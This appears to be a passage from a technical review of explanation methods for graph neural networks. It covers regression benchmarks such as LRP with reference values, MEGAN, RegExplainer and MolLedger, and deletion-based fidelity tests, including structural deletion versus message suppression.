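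Letzgus and colleagues chose the squared error to test their two ways of adapting LRP to a reference value, retraining the network and restructuring its last layers. For the correct attribution they used exact Shapley values of the clipped output, which limited them to data with few features:

- "max": the highest of eight random numbers, as in the auction
- "linear": a weighted sum in which four of eight features matter
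- "friedman": a nonlinear formula
- "diabetes": disease progression in 442 patients, from ten measurements
- "boston": 506 housing values, from 13 features

They trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons on each dataset. The three reference values lay a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the output at the zero input to the highest output. They left out predictions below the reference value because clipping fails for them.

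The experiments compared the proposed methods with two shortcuts. Scaling multiplies the ordinary LRP scores so that they add up to the difference from the reference value. Shifting subtracts an equal part of the reference value from every score. In the auction with a reserve price of 1,000, where the clipped Shapley values are 100 and 0, shifting gives the bidders about 180 and −80 (mean squared error about 6,500), scaling gives 62 and 38 (about 1,450), and restructuring gives 93 and 7 (about 50).

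To make the datasets comparable, they divided each error by that of random scores with the correct total, so a value of 1 is no better than chance. These are the results for the middle reference value:

| Dataset | Scaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| linear | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| friedman | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| diabetes | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
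| boston | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Over all datasets and reference values, restructuring reduced error by more than 22% relative to scaling, and retraining reduced it by 17%. The reduction ranged from about 15% on "max" to 34% on "friedman" for restructuring, and from 3% on "boston" to 27% on "friedman" for retraining. Both methods beat scaling in all 15 combinations of dataset and reference value. Restructuring had the lower error in nine of them and retraining in six, but the difference was often smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Shifting had an error up to 47 times that of random scores at high reference values.

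The comparison measures agreement with another attribution method, which also has distortions. Clipping creates interactions between features that the model doesn't have, as in the example of the land and the shed. This may be why the errors were larger on "linear" than on the nonlinear "friedman", although a weighted sum should be the easiest function to explain. The experiment can't separate LRP's errors from errors caused by clipping. It also uses tables of numbers, not graphs, and exact Shapley values take too much computation for most molecules.

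### Atom weights for LogP (2021)

The Crippen weights, which the 2020 benchmark used as the correct attribution for its regression task, avoid this problem. Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021), in *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, used the same task to test two additions to training. One pushes the dimensions of the atom states to be independent of each other, and the other pushes the output layer to rely on only a few of them. Both should help CAM, which multiplies the atom states by the output weights.

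They trained 80 networks for each combination of network type and training method. For benzene they report AUROC, and for LogP the Pearson correlation between the scores and the Crippen weights:

| Attribution method | Benzene, GCN | LogP, GCN | LogP, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| random scores | 0.61 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| the same, with both additions | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
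| CAM | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| the same, with both additions | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

CAM finds benzene rings almost perfectly, but for LogP its scores have a correlation of only 0.28 with the atom weights and account for about 8% of their variation. The additions to training hardly changed this.

Henderson and colleagues attribute this result to the task. The dataset contains measured solubilities, while the Crippen weights add up to LogP. The two properties are related, but the atoms that determine one need not determine the other. This explanation doesn't fit the signs of the correlations well. Substances with a high LogP tend to dissolve poorly in water, so good attributions for solubility should correlate negatively with the Crippen weights, but CAM's correlations are positive. Message passing may also play a part. Mixing the states of neighbouring atoms does little harm when the correct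 atoms form a ring, but it blurs weights that differ from one atom to the next. Henderson and colleagues note that extra graph layers spread the explanations out further. They suggest training the network on LogP itself as a cleaner test.

They also asked 15 medicinal chemists at Bayer to choose among four explanations for each of 24 predictions of solubility, melting point or logD, a measure related to LogP. The chemists chose the explanations from networks with both additions more often than chance, but their choices of ordinary CAM were indistinguishable from their choices of a random map. These choices show which explanations look right to experts, but a convincing explanation can still misrepresent the network. The additions made some predictions worse. For the two solubility measurements with the least data, the share of variance explained fell from 0.47 to 0.34 and from 0.52 to 0.43.

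### Motifs that add and subtract (2022)

*MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset of 5,000 random graphs with coloured nodes. Each red motif adds a constant to the graph's target value and each blue motif subtracts a constant, with a small random term added to the total. The correct attribution is therefore known by construction, and is positive for red motifs and negative for blue ones.

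The MEGAN network produces its own explanations. It has a negative channel for evidence that lowers the output and a positive channel for evidence that raises it, and each channel gives every node and edge a weight between 0 and 1. The readout uses these weights when it sums the node states, so the explanations affect the prediction. To make each channel represent the intended kind of evidence, an extra loss trains the positive channel to approximate the targets above a reference value, normally the training average, using only the sum of its node weights. The negative channel does the same for targets below the reference value.

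| Method | Correct answer | Node AUROC | Edge AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradients | all motifs together | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GNNExplainer | all motifs together | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| MEGAN, one channel | all motifs together | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| MEGAN, two channels | motifs separated by sign | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| MEGAN, two channels, trained on the correct motifs | motifs separated by sign | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In some graphs with both positive and negative motifs, GNNExplainer highlighted only one of them, which its objective allows. If a red motif adds 2 and a blue one subtracts 1, the prediction is 1, and a mask can reproduce it by giving the red motif's edges half weight and the blue motif's edges zero weight. The penalty on the mask's size even favours this solution.

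Signed attributions such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give a red motif a positive score and a blue one a negative score. Teufel and colleagues argue that existing methods can't show how a motif contributes because they give only one score per node or edge, but this is true only of masks, and the experiment included neither Integrated Gradients nor Shapley values. MEGAN's weights separate positive from negative contributions, but they aren't shares of the output. A motif that adds 3 and one that adds 1 could both have a weight of 1 without lowering the AUROC.

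Teufel and colleagues occasionally saw evidence leak into the channel for the opposite sign, or the two channels swap roles after an unlucky start. They recommend switching off one channel at a time after training to check that the output moves in the expected direction. They also acknowledge that the extra loss reduces the task to counting subgraphs. The synthetic dataset is a favourable test because its task is also to count subgraphs.

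### Subgraph explanations without class probabilities (2024)

MEGAN explains only its own predictions. *RegExplainer* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts GNNExplainer and PGExplainer to regression. Both are mask methods that explain an already trained network. For a classifier, they minimise the cross-entropy, which requires the probability that the network assigns to the label $Y$ given only the explanation subgraph $G^*$. A regression network outputs a number, such as 12.3, without a probability. Even if it output a continuous distribution over all possible values, the probability of exactly 12.3 would be zero.

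One can use the squared difference between the masked and the original prediction instead, as Lee and Mitrai did for flow rates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did the same for the older methods in their comparison. They call the cross-entropy intractable for continuous labels, which is true only without further assumptions. If errors follow a normal distribution with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, then

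$$-\log p(Y \mid G^*) = \frac{(Y - f(G^*))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

and minimising the squared difference is the same as minimising the cross-entropy.

RegExplainer instead uses InfoNCE, a loss that rewards the subgraph's prediction $Y^*$ for being closer to the right label than to the labels of other graphs. The idea rests on a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(Y^*; Y) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\mathrm{sim}(Y^*, Y)}{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{Y' \in \mathcal{Y}} \mathrm{sim}(Y^*, Y')}\right]$$

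Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and $\mathcal{Y}$ is a set of candidate labels. Suppose there are four candidates. If the right one has a similarity of 9 and the others 1 each, the average is 3 and the bound is log(9/3), or 1.10. If all four are equally similar, the bound is zero, because the subgraph doesn't help pick out the label.

The bound motivates the loss but guarantees little about it, because the derivation assumes a similarity function that matches the true ratio of probabilities, whereas RegExplainer uses the dot product of the network's graph embeddings. The loss in the code also differs from the formula, because its denominator omits the similarity in its numerator.

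### Mixing an explanation with another graph

A subgraph on its own can be unlike anything in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. A classifier may still choose the right class for such an input, because a small error rarely crosses the boundary between classes, but in regression every error changes the answer. On a dataset where the network had to count motifs, Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured a root mean squared error of 2.06 on whole graphs and 7.43 on explanation subgraphs.

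The remedy comes from classification. Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*, combine the explanation of graph $a$ with whatever is left of a random graph $b$ after removing the explanation of $b$:

$$G^{(\text{mix})}_a = G^*_a + (G_b - G^*_b)$$

If graph $a$ contains a house motif and graph $b$ a ring, the mixed graph should contain the house of $a$ and the background of $b$, joined by a few random edges. The mixed graph has an ordinary size, and the network should still predict "house".

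On six classification datasets, mixing raised GNNExplainer's edge AUC by between 1% and 32%. PGExplainer's AUC rose by up to 35.5%, from 0.68 to 0.92 on the house-or-ring dataset, and stayed at 0.999 on another dataset. Zhang, Luo and Wei left out fidelity because measuring it involves deleting parts of a graph, which causes the same distribution shift.

They also prove that a mixed graph is at least as close to the training data as the bare subgraph. The proof assumes that every graph consists of a part that determines the label and an independent rest, and that the method has already found the right part. The second assumption may fail early in training, when the "rest" of graph $b$ can still contain its motif.

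RegExplainer samples two other graphs for each target graph, a positive neighbour whose label is closer to the target's and a negative neighbour whose label is farther away. It mixes the target's explanation with the part of each neighbour that lies outside that neighbour's own explanation. An InfoNCE loss compares the embeddings of the two mixed graphs with those of the target and its neighbours, so training takes into account which neighbour's label is closer. The full objective also includes the squared difference between the predictions for the target and for the graph mixed with the positive neighbour, and a penalty on the size of the explanation.

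Mixing reduced the distribution shift but didn't remove it. The typical difference from the whole graph's prediction fell from 7.22 to 2.73 for counting motifs and from 12.40 to 8.22 for counting triangles.

### What RegExplainer achieved

The test used a three-layer GCN and four datasets:

- volume: the target is the sum of the node values, each between 0 and 100, inside a house motif
- counting: the target is the number of motifs
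- triangles: the target is the number of triangles in a random graph of 30 nodes
- Crippen: the molecules and atom weights of the 2020 benchmark, with each bond's weight set to the average of its two atoms' weights

The results are edge AUCs:

| Method | Volume | Counting | Triangles | Crippen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradients | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.479 | 0.426 |
| attention | 0.512 | 0.521 | 0.441 | 0.502 |
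| MixupExplainer | 0.471 | 0.868 | 0.663 | 0.499 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| GNNExplainer with RegExplainer | 0.588 | 0.629 | 0.537 | 0.541 |
| PGExplainer | 0.470 | 0.798 | 0.511 | 0.448 |
| PGExplainer with RegExplainer | 0.758 | 0.989 | 0.739 | 0.553 |

GNNExplainer performs at chance on all four datasets, and PGExplainer is well above chance only on the motif-counting task. Adding RegExplainer improves both methods on every dataset, and with it PGExplainer finds the motifs almost perfectly in the counting task. On the chemical data, the best result is 0.553, barely above chance.

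The paper reports an average gain of 0.175 over the second-best method. From the table, the gain is 0.12 if MixupExplainer counts as a competitor, so part of the benefit comes from the mixing that MixupExplainer already used. The result for volume is unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.177 over repeated runs.

The triangle result is also doubtful because the network may well have learned to count edges instead of triangles. In random graphs like these, where each pair of nodes has an edge with probability 0.2, predicting the number of triangles from the number of edges alone gives a typical error of about 5.2, and the network's error was 5.28. Ordinary message passing can't detect many kinds of ring, which is why Matuszek and colleagues left rings out of their hand-built motifs. A faithful attribution for a network that counts edges would score all edges about equally and have an AUC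 near 0.5. RegExplainer may reach 0.739 because edges between well-connected nodes are more likely to belong to a triangle.

Crippen has a graded target in which every atom has a weight, so it violates mixing's assumption that part of each molecule is irrelevant to the label. Joining two molecules with random bonds can also produce an impossible molecule. The correct attribution for a bond is the average of its two atoms' weights, which loses information, since a bond between atoms with weights of 0.4 and −0.4 has the same average as a bond between two atoms with weights of zero. Computing an AUC then requires dividing these averages into "important" and "unimportant". The network was also a mediocre predictor, with a typical error of 1.13 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 13. We therefore can't tell from the low AUC how much of the failure is due to the attribution method.

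Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to explain the predictions of graph networks on graph regression. That claim is too broad, and in their review of earlier work they acknowledge that existing methods had partly addressed the problem. The 2020 benchmark that supplied their chemical dataset scored attributions on a regression task. In the same year, Schnake and colleagues applied GNN-LRP to predicted molecular energies, and in 2022 Teufel and colleagues published a regression dataset with signed motifs. RegExplainer has a better claim to be the first to rework the objective of mask methods such as PGExplainer for regression.

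### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks still concentrate on classification. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues make this criticism in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) and include regression in their own benchmark, but that benchmark has no known correct attributions. It counts how many edges or features must change before the prediction changes. For a regression output, they have to define a change as passing a threshold, which reintroduces a kind of class boundary. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) uses contrastive learning to bring a classification technique to regression. It tests whether networks predict better on unfamiliar graphs, not whether they identify the right subgraph.

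Pairs of real molecules provide the closest recent equivalent to a known amount. *MolLedger* (Ji, 2026) compares molecules that share a core and differ in one fragment, using 11 properties relevant to how the body absorbs and processes a drug. An attribution should assign the measured difference between the two molecules to the fragment that changed.

For example, suppose two molecules with the same core have logD values of 2.0 and 2.5, and a network predicts both correctly. The fragment has an attribution score of 0.3 in the first molecule and 0.7 in the second, and the core has scores of 1.7 and 1.8. The fragments account for 0.4 of the 0.5 difference in logD. The explanation has an error of 0.1, because it wrongly attributes the remaining fifth of the difference to the core.

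For every property except logD, Ji found it hard to keep the core's score constant. LogD is the only one of these properties that is nearly a sum over atoms. Leakage isn't always an error of the attribution method, because a new fragment can change how the rest of the molecule behaves. When two parts interact, the measured difference doesn't determine how to divide the effect between them. The pairs also give only a total for each fragment, so they can't be used to test the scores of single atoms.

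The paper's own network, MolLedger, makes its prediction by adding up a score for each atom, so completeness holds by design. Ji applied the other methods to an ordinary GNN. LIME came close to completeness, Grad-CAM was far off, and Integrated Gradients came close only with more than twice the computing time of most other methods.

Ji also proves that a network of MolLedger's form can represent any function of the atoms. The proof divides each prediction among the atoms in proportion to arbitrary positive weights, which again shows that completeness isn't enough to make an attribution correct. An extra term in the training loss therefore pulls the atom scores towards known chemical quantities, such as the Crippen weights for logD. This improved the scores' agreement with other properties, such as whether an atom can accept a hydrogen bond, but those properties aren't independent of the quantities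 used in training. Atoms that accept hydrogen bonds are polar, and for the two tasks where the agreement improved most clearly, the extra term had pulled the scores towards a measure of polar surface area.

None of these tests separates the attribution method's errors from the network's. Matuszek and colleagues did this for motif detection by building the networks by hand. On those networks, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer mostly did no better than chance, which suggests that badly trained networks are not the only reason for their poor results in regression. A similar network that adds and subtracts known amounts would allow a direct test with the squared error, but nobody seems to have published one.

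## Deletion tests on trained graph networks

For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct attribution. Deletion tests don't need it. They remove the part of the graph that an explanation marks as important, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. Researchers call the result fidelity and measure it in two ways. Let $S_i$ be the explanation subgraph of graph $G_i$, $G_i \setminus S_i$ the graph without the edges of $S_i$, and $f$ the network's probability for the class it predicted. Over $N$ test graphs,

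$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus S_i) \big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ f(G_i) - f(S_i) \big]$$

Fid+ is the drop in the network's output when the explanation is removed, and Fid− is the drop when everything else is removed. If the network gives a class a probability of 0.9 on the whole graph, 0.3 without the explanation and 0.8 on the explanation alone, Fid+ is 0.6 and Fid− is 0.1. A good explanation should have a high Fid+ and a low Fid−.

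A correct explanation can score badly on one of the two measures, Fid+ and Fid−. Suppose a network detects benzene rings, a molecule has two, and the explanation marks one. Fid− is zero, because one ring is enough for the prediction. Fid+ is also zero, because the other ring remains after the deletion. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the measures by taking the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, which gives 0.72 for the example with probabilities and 0 for the benzene example.

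Neither measure accounts for the size of the explanation. If the explanation is the whole graph, Fid− is zero and Fid+ compares the full graph with one that has no edges. Fair comparisons therefore need explanations of equal size. Alternatively, one can delete edges gradually in order of importance and measure the area under the resulting curve.

### Names, labels and amounts

Papers use the names inconsistently, so a high Fid− can be good in one paper and bad in another. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) uses the formulas above. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) defines Fid− as the accuracy that remains when the network keeps only the selected features. Its best value, 0.903, is excellent by that definition, but under the formula above it would mean that the explanation preserves almost nothing. *What Does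 It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) calls Fid+ "necessity" and Fid− "sufficiency", which describe what the measures test.

Another form counts changed labels instead of measuring probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+^{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[ \hat y(G_i \setminus S_i) \neq \hat y(G_i) \big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class. With two classes, a fall in its probability from 0.51 to 0.49 counts because the prediction changes, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't.

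This form has no meaning for regression. If a network predicts an energy of −76.4, deleting almost any bond changes the number at least slightly. Without a threshold like the one Nerini and colleagues use, the share of changed outputs is therefore close to 100% for every explanation, including a random one. The real-valued form keeps the amount:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+^{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus S_i) \big|$$

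Like the squared error, the result depends on the target's unit, so a mean change of 0.5 in electronvolts becomes about 48 in kilojoules per mole. Dividing by the target's standard deviation makes datasets comparable, but large molecules still dominate the average when outputs grow with graph size.

The absolute value prevents changes in opposite directions from cancelling across graphs, but they can still cancel within one graph. If an explanation contains a group that adds 2 to the output and another that subtracts 2, deleting both may leave the output unchanged, although both matter. Deleting edges with positive and negative scores separately is therefore better.

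Signed scores in the output's unit also allow a stricter test, which compares an edge's score with how much the output falls when that edge is deleted. Even correct scores won't always match, because deleting an edge also removes its joint effects with other edges, as in the three-node example.

The deletion experiments in the rest of this section all use classifiers.

### Graphs the network has never seen

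Removing one bond from a benzene ring leaves a chain of six carbons, two of which may have an impossible number of bonds. Training on real molecules does not push a network toward sensible outputs for such a graph. If the network's prediction changes, the ring may have been important, or it may be unreliable on this kind of input. This distribution shift also affects the search for explanations.

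Unfamiliar inputs are a worse problem for Fid−, which keeps only the explanation. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a dataset of mutagenic molecules in which the responsible nitro group has just two edges. To compute Fid−, the network, which was trained on whole molecules, has to run on a graph with two edges. Unfamiliar inputs could also explain why the output of Voetberg and colleagues' neutrino network changed about as much when the network was given only the explanation as when the explanation was removed.

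A graph network's prediction can change even when no edge is deleted. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a GCN to classify random graphs by whether a house or a ring motif was attached. The GCN classified one graph correctly with all edge weights at 1, but misclassified it after they lowered the weights to 0.9 in the motif and 0.3 elsewhere. This left the motif almost intact and made it more prominent relative to the rest of the graph. Mask methods such as GNNExplainer produce weights like these at every step of their search.

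Their remedy is to train a substitute network on weighted graphs as well as the original ones, then explain the substitute. They prove that the two networks have the same explanation if both are close to the lowest possible error and the task has only one explanation. The proof doesn't cover a network that has learned a shortcut, a case where explanations are particularly useful.

### Repairing the test

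RegExplainer replaces the missing part of the graph with part of another graph. Other repairs change the network, the amount deleted, or how edges are removed. Each repair brings the input closer to the network's training data, but also changes what the test measures.

GInX-Eval (2023) retrains the network on graphs without the edges that an explanation marks as important. This measures whether the remaining edges contain enough information to predict the label, and a new network may find evidence that the original never used. Suppose the original recognises houses by their shape, but the average number of neighbours also reveals the label. Once the houses' edges are removed, the new network could learn to predict the label from whatever difference in the number of edges remains, and the test would wrongly suggest that the houses didn't matter to the original. Zheng and colleagues also object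 that people often have to explain a network they can't retrain.

F-Fidelity (2025) fine-tunes the network, which should change it less than training from scratch. The score still applies to the fine-tuned network, so one has to check that that network makes its predictions in the same way as the original.

Robust Fidelity, the method of Zheng and colleagues, leaves the network alone and deletes less. Let $E_\alpha$ be a random sample that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. For a single graph, the two measures become the averages over many samples of

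$$f(G) - f\big(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(G) - f\big(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S)\big)$$

The original measures correspond to $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$. In their tests, Zheng and colleagues set $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so they remove about a tenth of the explanation for Fid+ and about a tenth of the rest of the graph for Fid−, which keeps the altered graphs close to the originals.

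The measures were tested on four datasets with known motifs. The motifs were damaged by different amounts, with some of their edges removed and edges from elsewhere added. A good fidelity measure should give worse scores as the damage increases, so Fid+ should have a rank correlation of −1 with the damage. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the correlations for the original Fid+ ranged from −1.00 to +1.00, and four were positive. Robust Fid+ had a correlation of −0.99 or −1.00 in seven of the eight.

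The exception is a GIN on a dataset of trees with attached grids, where every fidelity measure gave the opposite of the expected result. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalises poorly there. It may also not rely on the grids, in which case a low score for them would be correct. Like the benchmarks with known motifs, this check assumes that the network uses the motif.

Partial deletion measures the average effect of removing a few of the explanation's edges, so it can miss redundancy within the explanation. Suppose a prediction changes only when two particular edges in the explanation are both removed. Deleting the whole explanation changes the prediction, but partial deletion with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ removes both edges in only 1% of the samples.

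### Noise instead of silence

*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the distribution shift to the masks. Multiplying a message by a number below 1 removes information and also makes the message smaller. If four messages have equal size and a mask blocks two of them, the mean squared size falls by half. The next layer then receives smaller inputs than it did in training, and the effect builds up with depth.

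They replace the lost part of the message with noise. For a message $m$ and a gate $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the new message is

$$\sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ has the same length as $m$ and a random direction. With $\rho = 1$ the message is unchanged, and with $\rho = 0$ it is pure noise. Its expected squared length is the same for every $\rho$.

NICE uses this noise to search for explanations, but one of its experiments also shows how noise would work in a deletion test. On two ring tasks from B-XAIC, Luo and colleagues used the correct edges as the explanation and then random edges of the same number. The table gives the normalised loss in the network's prediction:

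| Task | Explanation | Masking | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than four rings | correct edges | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| more than four rings | random edges | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| ring of more than six atoms | correct edges | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ring of more than six atoms | random edges | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Noise disturbs the prediction much less than masking does, but the effect is the same for correct and random edges, so a noise-based test couldn't distinguish the two explanations on these tasks. Masking is hardly better, since the only visible difference, 0.36 against 0.48, is smaller than the standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.18.

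Noise also leaves a message of the usual size on the edge, so the test shows whether the message's content matters but not what the network would predict if the bond didn't exist.

### Two ways to remove an edge

"Removing an edge" can mean two things. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on it, such as degrees and attention coefficients. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero and leaves all the other coefficients unchanged.

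Suppose a node averages three messages, 6, 9 and 3, to get 6, and a test removes the edges that carry the 9 and the 3. With structural deletion, the node has one neighbour left, so the average is 6/1 = 6. With message suppression, the node still divides by three, so the average is 6/3 = 2. The node's result is unchanged in the first case and falls by 4 in the second.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two interventions give the same output for any graph and any set of removed edges if every layer meets two conditions:

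- Adding a message of zero doesn't change the combined result. A sum satisfies this. A mean doesn't, because the zero still counts in the denominator.
- The coefficient on a surviving edge doesn't depend on which other edges exist.

The readout must also depend only on the final node states. The proof is by induction on the layers. Both interventions start from the same node features. If the states entering a layer are the same, the messages on the surviving edges are the same, and so are their coefficients, by the second condition. Message suppression also adds zeros, which make no difference by the first condition. The states leaving each layer are therefore the same, and so is the readout.

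A GIN meets both conditions, but a GCN and a GATv2 (a revised version of the GAT) violate the second. In untrained networks on a small graph, the largest difference in the output was 0.605 for a GCN, 0.715 for a GATv2 and zero for a GIN. The proof also holds for regression, since it doesn't require the output to be a class score. The distribution shift remains, because a GIN also has to process a molecule with a missing bond.

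For a layer that sums its messages, the researchers also show where the first difference comes from. If $U$ is the set of removed edges, $E$ the set of all edges and $\psi_{uv}$ the message from $u$ to $v$, the two results at node $v$ differ after the first layer by

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U} \big[ c_{uv}(E\setminus U) - c_{uv}(E) \big]\, \psi_{uv}$$

The sum contains only surviving edges. If the example is written as a sum with coefficients of 1/3, the surviving message's coefficient rises from 1/3 to 1, which gives (1 − 1/3) × 6 = 4. A deletion score can therefore reflect a change in the weight of the surviving edges. Larger changes in the coefficients don't always produce a larger difference, because the messages can have opposite signs and cancel.

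A chemist who wants to know what the network would predict without a bond needs structural deletion, while someone studying whether the network uses the information passed along the bond needs message suppression. Both interventions can take the network outside its training conditions, because structural deletion can produce impossible molecules and message suppression can produce combinations of coefficients and messages that never occur in training.

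### Crossing the explanation with the test

Explanation methods also remove edges or scale them down gradually, so the same choice applies to them. Integrated Gradients on edges can apply its gates before the network computes degrees and attention, which corresponds to structural deletion, or afterwards, which corresponds to message suppression. Di Mauro and colleagues computed both rankings and tested each with both kinds of deletion. They removed the highest-ranked 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the edges, and scored the results by the area under the curve of output changes.

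Suppose the four scores are:

| Ranking built with | Structural test | Message test |
|---|---|---|
| structural gates | 5 | 4 |
| message gates | 3 | 6 |

The structural ranking leads by 2 in the structural test, and the message ranking leads by 2 in the message test. Di Mauro and colleagues call it "matched superiority" when each ranking wins the test that matches it. The sum of the two leads, here 4, is the interaction, which measures how much the comparison between the rankings depends on the test. It can be positive even if one ranking wins both tests. If the leads were −1 and 2, the message ranking would win both tests and the interaction would be 1.

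The experiment used nine graph classification datasets, four synthetic and five real. For each combination of dataset and network type, the researchers trained 40 networks, with two to five layers and ten random seeds per depth. They explained up to 50 test graphs per network. They excluded the networks for the toxicity dataset Tox21 from the fidelity results because these predicted the same class for nearly every molecule. This left eight combinations with a GCN and three with a GATv2.

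The GINs served as a control because theory predicts that the two tests agree exactly on them. The largest difference in the class score was less than 0.00001, which is rounding error, so differences between the tests on other networks are unlikely to come from faults in the code.

These are the results for the other networks. The two leads use the logit, the raw class score before the softmax:

| Dataset and network | Structural ranking's lead in the structural test | Message ranking's lead in the message test | Interaction, logit | Interaction, margin | Interaction, probability |
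|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 | −0.542 | 0.043 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 | 6.241 | 0.216 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.497 | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 | 2.303 | 0.103 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 | 1.354 | 0.097 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 | 2.225 | 0.246 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 | 1.662 | 0.141 |
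| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 | 2.507 | 0.131 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 | 0.595 | 0.056 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 | 0.549 | 0.084 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 | 1.062 | 0.151 |

On the logit, the interaction is positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and in each of those 10 it is positive for all ten training seeds. In nine combinations, each ranking does better than the other on its own test. On Synth-Dist, where the task is to determine whether two house motifs are close together, the message ranking does better on both tests. On BA-2Motifs, the dataset with houses and rings, the interaction varies with depth, from +0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

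A benchmark that uses only one kind of deletion can therefore favour explanation methods that use the same kind. The version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a common software library for graph networks, applies its mask after normalisation, as message suppression does. If it scores worse than another method under structural deletion, part of the gap may come from this mismatch. The 11 combinations aren't a random sample of networks, and all three with a GATv2 use molecules, so they don't show how common the effect is elsewhere.

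### Which output, and which edges

The columns for the margin and the probability contain the same deletions, measured on a different output. For class $c$ and logits $z_k$, the margin is

$$z_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

With two classes, the margin is the difference between the two logits. Suppose they are 5 and 1. If a deletion lowers both by 2, the first class's logit falls from 5 to 3, but the margin stays at 4 and the probability of the first class at 0.98. If another deletion raises the second logit from 1 to 4, the first logit doesn't change, but the margin falls to 1 and the probability to 0.73. When the network is very confident, the probability barely changes with the margin. A fall in the margin from 10 to 7 lowers it by less than 0.001.

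For two combinations, the conclusion depends on whether the output is the logit, the margin or the probability. On SPMotif, the interaction is clear only on the logit, and on BA-2Motifs, only on the probability. The interaction is positive in ten of the 11 combinations on the logit, nine on the margin and ten on the probability. Each ranking does best on its own test in nine, eight and nine combinations, respectively. A regression network with one output doesn't require this choice, but choosing whether to explain a price or its logarithm is similar.

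It also matters whether the test removes one direction of an edge or both. The table treats the two directions as separate edges, so a test can block the message from atom A to atom B while B still sends one to A. When Di Mauro and colleagues summed the scores for the two directions and removed whole edges, the interaction was positive and each ranking performed best on its own test in all 11 combinations. On BA-2Motifs, the interaction changed from −0.263 to +0.332. Breaking ties in the scores at random changed none of the conclusions.

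### Unstable masks

Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the experiment with GNNExplainer, using one mask on the structure and one on the messages. Each mask won its own test in only four of the 11 combinations. They treat this result as exploratory because GNNExplainer often produced very different rankings for the same graph when restarted. They used 100 optimisation steps and five restarts for each graph, but a separate trial with up to 1,600 steps didn't produce stable rankings either.

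The comparison between structural deletion and message suppression doesn't depend on stable masks, because both methods test the same ranking. Their scores differed in seven of the 11 combinations on the logit and in nine on the probability. On BA-2Motifs, message suppression gave the higher score on the logit but the lower score on the probability.

Counting changed labels can also lead to a different conclusion than measuring the logit. Di Mauro and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX on mutagenic molecules, using structural deletion and removing the same number of edges for each method. Removing GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted class more often, by 7 percentage points, but the two methods didn't clearly differ in how much they lowered the logit or the margin.

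### High scores from other causes

A high Fid+ shows that the output is sensitive to removing a particular set of edges in a particular way. It doesn't show that the explanation method found those edges by examining the network. Di Mauro and colleagues cite two papers on this problem. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) show that an explanation can do well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) construct explanations that score well without explaining the model.

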